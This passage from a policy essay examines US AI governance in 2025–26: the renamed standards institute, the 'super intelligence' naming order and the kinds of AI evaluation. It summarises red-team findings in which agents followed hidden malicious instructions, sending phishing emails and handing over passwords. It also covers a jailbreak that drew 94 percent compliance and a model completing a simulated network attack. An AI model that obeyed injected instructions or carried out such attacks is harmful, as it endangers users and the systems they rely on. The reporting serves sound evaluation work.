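Which description is better depends largely on the camp. The national-security camp gained the most. The industry-growth camp gained an advocate abroad, but the institute could still embarrass companies with a bad test result. The catastrophic-risk camp kept the tests for mass-casualty weapons but lost an explicit instruction to look for dangerous autonomy. The important change for the rights camp had come in March, and none of the six tasks reversed it. Britain's alignment programme grew after the renaming there, which partly answered fears about the word "security". Lutnick's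 list gave the American institute no comparable programme.

### Directors, reports and the White House

None of the six tasks required the institute to publish what it found. In 2026 this omission became important.

That April, as ABC News reported, the institute got a new director, who lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. By August, members of Congress were asking why the institute had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. In November, NIST released draft guidance on measuring uplift for comment, but this covers how to run a test rather than how a particular model did.

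Ending publication is a serious loss for a body that can't block a release, because developers and officials can ignore a private warning. Publication lets hospitals and banks choose another supplier, and lets legislators see that a voluntary system has failed. ABC News draws a comparison with car testing, in which government researchers crash cars into walls with dummies in the seats, share the data with the public and set national standards. The AI institute never had the power to set national standards, and it has now stopped sharing its data with the public.

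Nobody in government has given a full public explanation. Secrecy is a possible reason, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could be dangerous. But Lutnick's list assigned unclassified evaluations to the institute, and the institute could leave dangerous details out of a report and still publish the score. The turnover of directors might also explain a delay, since an acting head who runs all of NIST has little time to approve reports, but it is a weaker explanation for a halt that lasted for months.

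Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the institute formally belongs to the Commerce Department. The two knew about the conversations but had left the government, so their account is at least partly second-hand. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute, but said Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science and technology advisers for a report on risks, and would keep the United States in the lead.

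Critics fear that this arrangement could politicise decisions about dangers as serious as biological weapons, and that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a group that works on science and security policy, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts to make policy in this field. The informality is a large part of the problem. Congress can summon the commerce secretary to explain an order to the institute to withhold a report, but there may be no order to find if an adviser suggests the same thing in an unrecorded call.

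Others think the institute would gain from being closer to the president, because it could become more prominent and perhaps get more money. This is a reasonable argument, since companies can easily ignore an institute with a small budget, no permanent head and no legal powers, but would find that harder if its findings reached the president's staff the same day. The institute would still need a very large increase in funding, because even doubling its budget would give it only about a quarter of what its British counterpart gets.

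The two sides also value different things. One wants companies to pay attention to the institute, which is easiest to achieve if it is close to the president, and the other wants the public to believe its results, for which independence helps most. An institute might be both close and independent for a time, if the White House wants accurate reports and lets it publish them. By November 2026 the informal reporting had begun, but the institute had neither received a larger budget nor resumed publishing, so the evidence favored the critics.

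### The order of 29 September

Trump proposed the name "super intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

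A week after the speech, on 29 September, he signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). He presented it alongside a voluntary accord with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Executive departments and agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the order applies only as far as the law allows.

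The order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that law covers any machine-based system that, for objectives people have set, can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The order therefore changes only the label, and readers still have to look up "artificial intelligence" in the statute to find out what "super intelligence" covers.

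The order gave Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress and to say whether it should replace the one in the statute. The deadline fell on 28 November. By 6 December the press had reported no draft, though Kratsios could have sent one to Congress without announcing it. A draft would not change the law unless Congress passed it.

The administration has given two kinds of reason for the new word, and the first is accuracy. In the order, Trump says that today's technologies go far beyond what people imagined when they first used the term "artificial intelligence". The term dates from 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. According to the order, frontier systems amplify human ingenuity and open up new forms of creativity, as well as imitating or automating separate parts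 of human intelligence. The White House made a similar point in a fact sheet, objecting that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

The other reason is promotional. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, wanted federal officials to have a word that conveys the technology's "full promise and opportunities". She connected the name with American innovation, economic strength and better lives, according to Silverman (2026), in *Donald Trump moves to ban "AI"*. The name itself now expresses the industry-growth camp's case for AI. Trump was a little more cautious in conversation on 4 December, when he said that the technology was indeed super, but that it might sometimes be "too super" and people had to be a bit careful with it.

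The accuracy argument for the new name would be stronger if the order applied the name only to the systems it praises. "Artificial" can mean "fake", as in artificial flowers, and some people may hear it that way, although McCarthy's term can equally mean intelligence that people have made. But the order describes "today's frontier systems", while its definition covers any program that makes predictions or recommendations. A ten-year-old program that ranks job applicants by counting keywords has not amplified anyone's ingenuity, but federal reports now call it Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) notes that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. That seems fair for frontier systems but too generous for the other programs the definition covers.

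### How the agencies complied

The State Department's written policy goes furthest. An internal cable extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempted legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). The department's own usage is less consistent. On its web page for Pax Silica, an initiative to protect the AI supply chain, it calls the project its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times further down.

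The Energy Department has a similar problem with older names. It announced research awards meant to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed from its science office had "AI" in their titles. Some of these names can't easily change. One project's name, MAESTRO, is an acronym for a phrase that includes "Multi-agent AI Expert".

NASA managers pushed to quickly change the agency's communications and digital systems, and employees worried about it, according to internal documents and meeting recordings cited in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026). As a result, a public page that NASA published in May 2024 now has the title *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), with a note that the agency is updating its communications because of the order. A future reader who sees only the title and the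 original date could conclude that NASA was writing about super intelligence in 2024. The State Department's exception for historical records avoids this kind of error.

By the day after the order, NIST, the institute's parent, had changed the heading of its main AI page to "Super intelligence". The page still links to NIST's best-known AI guidance, the "AI Risk Management Framework", which kept its name. A newcomer might reasonably think that super intelligence and AI are two technologies, and that the framework is about the less advanced one.

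The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Officials rearranged the old name rather than just replacing "AI" with "SI", which would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation". The new acronym keeps the first four letters of the old one, but its "AI" stands for "Advancing Innovation". The new name also puts innovation ahead of standards, although the tasks that NIST lists for the centre all come from Lutnick's statement. NIST has announced no changes to the centre's work to accompany the 2026 switch from "AI" to "super intelligence", whereas the work did change in 2025 when "standards and innovation" replaced "safety".

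The order doesn't bind anyone outside the executive branch. Silverman notes that businesses, researchers, journalists and the public may still write "AI", and that a president can't override a law merely because he prefers other words. In October Trump asked when the *Wall Street Journal* would adopt the new name, and he has called people who still use the old one "the enemy". Some politicians have refused to switch, including Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who ordered his state's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence" whatever terminology the federal government might use. Many frontier developers are based in California, so a company there may now describe the same product as AI on state forms and as SI on federal forms.

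In early December, Democratic Representative Ted Lieu guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not say "SI" except to describe a frontier language model at or near what he called "the high bar of super intelligence". He was defending an older meaning of the term against the president's.

### What a ban on superintelligence would ban

The standard definition of the older sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A chess program that beats every human player isn't a superintelligence by this definition, because it can only play chess. Neither is a chatbot that discusses every field at the level of a good undergraduate, because it isn't smarter than the best humans. The technology industry still mostly uses the word in this sense and writes it as one word, whereas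 Trump's order writes it as two capitalized words.

Much of the catastrophic-risk camp's case is about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its preamble described superintelligence as systems that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and Prince Harry.

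The statement clearly calls for development to stop, but it doesn't specify who should enforce the ban, how they should recognise a superintelligence before anyone has built one, or who should decide that scientists have reached a consensus. The order later added an ambiguity about the word itself, because the government of the country where most of the leading developers work now uses nearly the same word for something else. Lieu's usage falls between the two.

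| Sense of the word | What nobody could develop | What would stay legal |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's: beyond the best human minds in nearly every field | Systems that outdo everyone at almost everything | Ordinary chatbots, hiring software, chess programs |
| Lieu's: frontier language models at or near that level | Possibly the next generation of frontier models | Older models and systems with a single purpose |
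| The order's: anything the law defines as AI | Nearly all new AI, including spam filters | Systems that already exist, and software that makes no predictions, recommendations or decisions |

In Bostrom's sense, the ban would at first affect almost no one who uses AI. It would be hard to apply near the boundary, because developers improve models in steps, and a model might reach the best human level in mathematics long before it does so in law or surgery. A regulator would have to decide how many fields make "nearly every field", and would probably want to act well before a system crossed that line, since it might be hard to stop afterwards. In practice the regulator would need a warning threshold, such as a set of test scores or an amount of computing power used in training. That would move the ban some way towards Lieu's sense, in which a system only has to be close to the line.

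The same sentence is absurd when read in the order's sense. Under the ban, a hospital could keep its existing software for reading X-rays but couldn't commission a better version. NASA couldn't train a new program to sort pictures of Mars. The ban would even stop people from developing better AI tools for detecting cyberattacks, which the catastrophic-risk and national-security camps both want.

The two conditions for lifting the ban also change their meaning. In Bostrom's sense of "superintelligence", scientists would have to agree on how to control systems more capable than they are, which is a single question, though a hard one. In the order's sense, they would have to agree on the safety of spam filters, hiring software and frontier models together. They could approve the spam filters quickly and still argue about the frontier models for decades. A government that wanted to allow the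 harmless systems would then have to separate out the dangerous ones, and it would need another word for them because "superintelligence" would now cover both.

The term's two meanings could also make public support hard to measure. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute released around the time of the statement, 64 percent thought that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it had been proved safe and controllable. The question used the word "superhuman", so the answers concern something like Bostrom's sense. If a pollster now asked whether the government should prohibit "super intelligence", some people might think of a machine that outwits humanity and others of the assistant on their phone. Low support for a ban could mean that people no longer feared such a machine, or just that they liked their assistant.

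A court would be unlikely to read a ban on superintelligence in the order's sense, because Congress would almost certainly write its own definition and an executive order can't change the meaning of a statute. The signatories of 2025 also explained what they meant before Trump adopted the word. The confusion is more likely to affect public debate. In the first days of December 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, declared AI a national emergency and called on Congress both to pause advanced AI and to ban superintelligence. In Bostrom's sense these are two demands, a temporary one about current development and a stronger one about where it might lead. In the order's sense, the ban would cover everything in the pause. An opponent could say Sanders wants to outlaw all AI and cite the federal government's own vocabulary.

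The opposite misunderstanding is also possible. When a White House spokesperson calls the United States "the world leader in Super Intelligence", she is talking about AI in general. Someone who knows only the older sense may think the government is racing to build a machine that no human could match. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was using that older sense when he recently wrote that it is hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

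Federal officials have the most awkward task because they need to discuss both superintelligence and the other kinds of AI that the order requires them to call "Super Intelligence". As Chalmers recommends, they can drop the disputed word and write "a system that outperforms the best humans in nearly every field". That works in a technical report but is too long for a headline or slogan. It would also be of limited help if Congress banned superintelligence by name, because the agency in charge would have to quote the statute. Its guidance would then prohibit "superintelligence" and promote "Super Intelligence", terms that differ only in their capital letters and a space.

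## The different tests called "evaluation"

Anyone who evaluates an AI system has to decide what to test, which data or people to test it on, what to measure and which results count as bad. Someone also has to decide who sees the results and what happens next. The civil rights lawyer, the biosecurity researcher and the intelligence official from the earlier example would make almost all of these decisions differently. Since 2025 the American government has also wanted to know whether chatbots have a political slant, which requires another kind of test.

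### Bias audits

The best-known law on bias audits is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It covers software that scores or screens people for a job or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

The auditor usually uses records of how the software has treated real applicants, or other test data if there are too few records. The auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Black women. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor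 compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, suggests possible discrimination. The women's ratio of 0.70 is below that, but New York's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer has to publish a summary of the ratios and tell applicants in advance that it uses the software, but it may then keep using the software however bad the ratios are. The law's fines, of up to $1,500 per violation, are for a missing audit or notice. A rejected applicant could still cite a bad ratio in a lawsuit under older discrimination laws, which may be the audit's most useful consequence.

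The impact ratio does not depend on how many people applied. If the software treated men and women alike and 100 of each applied, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 40 selected against 28 about 7 times in 100, so that gap is fairly weak evidence against the software. If it selected 400 of 1,000 men and 340 of 1,000 women, the ratio would be 0.85, which satisfies the rule of thumb, but chance alone would produce so large a gap only about once in 200 times. The ratio also does not show the cause of a gap. More of the men might have had the right licence for the job, or the software might have marked down anyone with a career break. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so software that rejected everyone over 50 could get perfect ratios.

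Few employers seem to publish audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use such software, and an employer decides for itself whether its software "substantially" assists a decision. An employer that gets a bad ratio can have a manager review each recommendation, conclude that the law no longer applies and publish nothing. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who work in or study the audit business. They similarly found that the law defined its main terms so loosely that auditors, software vendors and employers had to work out for themselves what it required.

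In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to make test complaints, operators sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place. Rejected applicants also usually can't tell that software discriminated against them, so complaints would probably be rare even if violations were common.

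A law can specify an evaluation down to the formula and still leave open whether anyone has to carry it out. The law's supporters in the rights and fairness camp got the test they wanted, but employers have been able to avoid it.

### Uplift studies

For biosecurity researchers, the important comparison is between people who have a model and people who don't. In an *uplift study*, researchers randomly assign volunteers to use either the model or ordinary resources such as a search engine, then give both groups the same task. For safety, the task is usually a harmless stand-in for the dangerous one. If 20 percent of the volunteers succeed without the model and 35 percent succeed with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

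The researchers could describe this uplift in at least three ways. The success rate rose by 15 percentage points, from 20% to 35%, or by a factor of 1.75. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose from 0.25 to about 0.54, a factor of 2.15. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that doubled a novice's chances, this model would fall below the threshold if the company compared success rates and exceed it if the company compared odds. Such a promise therefore needs to specify which measure has to double.

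The number of volunteers also matters. With 100 in each group, the researchers could be fairly confident that the true increase was between about 3 and 27 points. With 20 in each group, the range would be from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 42, so the result would be consistent with both a harmless model and a very dangerous one. Laboratory space, training and supervision are expensive, and many studies are small.

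One of the largest real studies is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues. Between June and August 2025, they had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the novices with access to language models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet. The model group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent), but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

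This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, and even ten successes in the model group would not have been a statistically clear increase. Developers have also released far stronger models since the summer of 2025. The paper appeared in February 2026, so a regulator that required results like these for every model would either delay releases by months or learn about any danger long after release.

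Written tests are faster and can give a very different impression. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with the model scored 63 percent. Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out a serious danger and released the model under stricter safeguards. A good plan can still fail in the laboratory, where a beginner may contaminate the cells. But someone who already has laboratory skills might lack only the plan, in which case Anthropic's test would be more relevant.

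Researchers can't easily compare results from studies that differ so much in their tasks, volunteers and measures. The US institute's draft guidance on uplift, Special Publication 2400-801, could help. NIST published it on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February. An earlier CAISI draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers tests without human participants. It was open for comment until the end of March 2026 and is voluntary for developers.

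Even "uplift" has more than one meaning. CAISI's list of its own work includes uplift studies that measure how much AI raises productivity across a range of tasks. The design is the same, with some people working with a model and others without one. If the volunteers were accountants, the industry-growth camp would welcome a rise from 20 to 35 percent, and the company could advertise it.

### Testing the model without the volunteers

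Most dangerous-capability evaluations put questions or tasks directly to a model, because a laboratory can then test dozens of models in the time one trial with volunteers takes, without recruiting anyone. One example is DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US institute and released in October 2026. Experts wrote its 600 chemistry questions, which cover subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. The questions could come from an honest chemist or someone planning a poisoning, whereas older benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests.

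FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models typically answered about half of them correctly, and the best answered about two-thirds. Scale also compared the models' and experts' judgments of how dangerous each question was, and these judgments varied a great deal. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, was most surprised that models usually answered even the questions they had flagged as potentially dangerous. She had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she found no such pattern.

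Sehwag said Scale wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The accuracy scores alone can't establish that, because the benchmark has no comparison group of novices working without a model. A model might answer two-thirds of the questions correctly, but a novice might have been able to look up all of those answers. The finding about refusals doesn't depend on such a comparison, and it is probably more useful for now because a developer can act on it by changing the model's training.

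DualChem has no pass mark either. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The questions are secret so that developers can't train models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy but means outsiders can't check whether a question is badly written. The government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national-security topics to start with. If it had asked for a benchmark on discrimination in career advice, the same company could have recruited employment lawyers and built one in much the same way.

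Scale sells testing to companies as well as governments. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. That overstates it, because the British and American institutes also test models, though they need the developer's consent if the model is private. Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to companies. New York's audits have the same weakness as evaluations by company-chosen vendors, because the employer or its software vendor selects the auditor. A clearinghouse would suit the rights camp and the catastrophic-risk camp equally well, even if they disagreed about what the auditors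 should look for.

### The reports on Chinese models

The US institute's best-known evaluations are comparisons with Chinese models. It began publishing them after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for them in July 2025. Unlike the tests above, a competitive assessment has no natural threshold, because its purpose is to show which side is ahead. The four main reports were as follows.

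| Published | Chinese model | Compared with | Main results | Political narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 | Behind in performance, cost and security | Four times as many as American models |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, still behind overall | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
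| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind, but cheap | None reported |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models, GLM-5.2 | Well behind in cyberattacks | Outside the scope |

For the first report, CAISI ran the models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built with universities and other agencies. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks. The security tests produced larger differences. In one, the evaluators gave AI agents a job and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed those instructions 12 times as often as American frontier models did, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. In another test, the evaluators used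 a common trick for getting round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The evaluators also asked politically sensitive questions and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, while the American models did so in 2 to 3 percent. The fourfold figure is accurate for Chinese, but in English the difference is only two or three answers in a hundred.

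Lutnick went further, saying the results showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Testing laboratories don't usually announce their results alongside a government official's praise for domestic products. This gives readers a reason to look closely at the design of the tests, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

Some design choices did favour the headline. The finding that DeepSeek's models "cost more" came from a comparison with one American model, which cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. The political test measured only Beijing's narratives, so it can show that the American models repeat them less often, but not that those models are politically neutral. None of the main findings was a back door,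 although Lutnick had told the institute to look for them and official warnings about Chinese technology had mentioned them for years. The 94 percent figure describes a model without additional protection. A bank could add its own filters, while a criminal could download the weights and try to remove the remaining refusals.

The later reports are harder to dismiss as advertising. In its second report, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat all the American models it was compared with on one set of mathematics problems, scoring 93.1 percent against GPT-5's 91.8. The political test used a larger set of questions than before, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, and with very few in Spanish and Arabic. In English the figure was about 7 percent,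 so someone who tested it only in that language might reasonably have concluded that it had hardly any problem.

The third report reversed the finding on cost. CAISI (2026) looked for an American model similar to DeepSeek V4 Pro in price and ability, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and across all seven it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. An institute that only wanted to promote American products would probably have left this out.

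The same report contains the estimate that Chinese models trail by eight months. The method comes from school examinations, where statisticians use it to estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are at the same time. If model *i* has capability *θ*ᵢ and task *j* has difficulty *δ*ⱼ, the model solves the task with probability

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)).

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The evaluators found the capabilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, then converted the capabilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. GPT-5, released about eight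 months before DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed at a similar level.

The eight-month lag depends on CAISI's decision to give equal weight to five fields, which were cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The two models were almost level in mathematics, with 96 and 99 percent on one competition, but on the cyber benchmark DeepSeek scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71. DeepSeek's own published results, on different benchmarks, put its model level with American ones only two months old. CAISI's estimate deserves more trust than the developer's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores and some of the questions were secret. But a school that wanted a mathematics tutor would learn little from the estimate, because it combines all five fields.

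### One test, two readings

UK AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July, a week after the launch of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, and four days before Moonshot's target date for publishing its weights. The evaluators used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

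The evaluators also had the models attack a simulated company network, in a sequence of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the leading American models got to step 28.5 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The network had no human defenders and the designers had deliberately left a way in, so the result doesn't show that it could break into a well-run bank. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once somebody had given it initial access.

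A reader from the national-security camp can take these results as a competitive assessment that America won comfortably. A reader from the catastrophic-risk camp can take them as a dangerous-capability evaluation with a worrying result, even though the model trailed the American ones, because it had completed the attack once and anyone would soon be able to download it, after which nobody could recall it. The American models were more capable of carrying out attacks, but the evaluators had switched off some of their safeguards to measure this, and the public versions have those safeguards on.

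The AI Security Institute has used the same kind of test to make a different comparison. In its report on trends, it examined how far open-weight models trail private ones in cyberattacks. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the open-weight models most capable of such attacks. Both are Chinese, but an American open-weight model with the same scores would raise the same concern.

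There are also good reasons to make the national comparison. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025, and the firms that build products on them can't all afford to run 19 benchmarks. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found in its own tests that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's "information guidance", which shapes what a model says instead of simply blocking topics. That is a problem for a European newspaper or school that wants a cheap model, and a buyer could not detect it with a mathematics test. The US institute's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 included no test for it.

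### The NSA's secret benchmark

The results of another American test were never meant for the public. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security, Executive Order 14409, gave a group of agencies until 1 August to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, then decides which models are "covered frontier models".

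The order defines "frontier" only by cyber capabilities, so a model could lead the world in biology and not be covered. A high score means that the government would like to see the model early, not that the model has failed. Developers can voluntarily give the government 30 days of access before they release the model to other "trusted partners", whom they can choose together with officials. The aim is to let hospitals, banks and utilities find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a similar model. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* points out that Trump can't legally compel companies to wait, and the White House text expressly rules out any reading of the section that would create a licence or other mandatory approval.

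Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train on a public set and attackers could learn useful techniques from it. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director controls both the standard and the decision about who meets it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, since they have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, because companies currently can't tell why a competitor got a powerful model weeks before they did.

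The NSA's benchmark measures whether a model can do something harmful, as a dangerous-capability evaluation does, but it serves the national-security camp's goal of getting a powerful tool to defenders first. The catastrophic-risk camp benefits somewhat if hospitals repair their systems in time, but the benchmark doesn't test for biological weapons or loss of control, and it provides no way to stop a model that does badly.

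### Testing for political neutrality

The NSA has a fairly clear idea of what it is measuring, but almost every important word is open to dispute in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order Trump signed in July 2025. It restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy to those that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order's leading example of an ideology to keep out is "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

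Trump could cite a real failure. In early 2024, Google's Gemini changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures it generated, and Google suspended the feature. Few historians would defend these pictures, but cases are harder to judge when there is no historical record to check against.

Suppose a user asks an image generator for ten engineers and it produces ten men. The developer retrains it to produce five men and five women. Someone from the rights and fairness camp would probably say the developer had reduced bias, because the first version reinforced a stereotype. Someone who supports the order could say the developer had introduced bias by manipulating the representation of the sexes for ideological reasons. A statistician might want a third version that matched the real share of women among engineers, which is well below half in the United States. All three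 could agree that AI should be "unbiased" but would give the developer incompatible instructions.

Chalmers's method helps to some extent. Without the word "bias", the three people can say whether they want a picture to match the present workforce, to match an ideal or to leave the training data alone. They still disagree, so the dispute isn't merely verbal. But several other things that evaluators call bias are separate subjects, and a model could treat job applicants and Democrats fairly and still recommend military force in a crisis. The impact ratio in New York measures how software treats groups of applicants. The US institute's work on "foreign political bias" concerns the narratives of another state. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave DeepSeek's model more than 400 invented international crises to see whether it tended to favour force. Its choices resembled those of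 models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation.

The White House budget office issued guidance for federal buyers on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. Contracts for language models must require compliance with the two principles, and a vendor that breaks them and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its product. To check compliance, agencies ask vendors for documents such as a description of the model, its rules for acceptable use and a way for users to report bad outputs. For some purchases they can ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own tests for bias. The guidance sets no benchmark or pass mark, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A vendor can't be sure in advance whether it has complied, and may find it safest to avoid whatever the current administration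 dislikes.

Companies have developed their own measures. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair has one request from the left and one from the right, such as a request to argue for a Democratic health policy and one to argue for a Republican alternative. A second model judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of the pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent.

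This is a sensible test of whether a chatbot helps both parties equally. It doesn't measure whether the chatbot is right when one party is wrong about a fact, and in those cases the order's two principles can conflict. If a user asks whether employers discriminate against applicants with Black-sounding names, a truthful answer would mention the field experiments in which many of them did. A buyer who considers systemic racism a dogma could report that answer as a violation. Treating two American parties equally is also a narrow kind of neutrality that would seem odd in a country with six parties.

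### One model, five results

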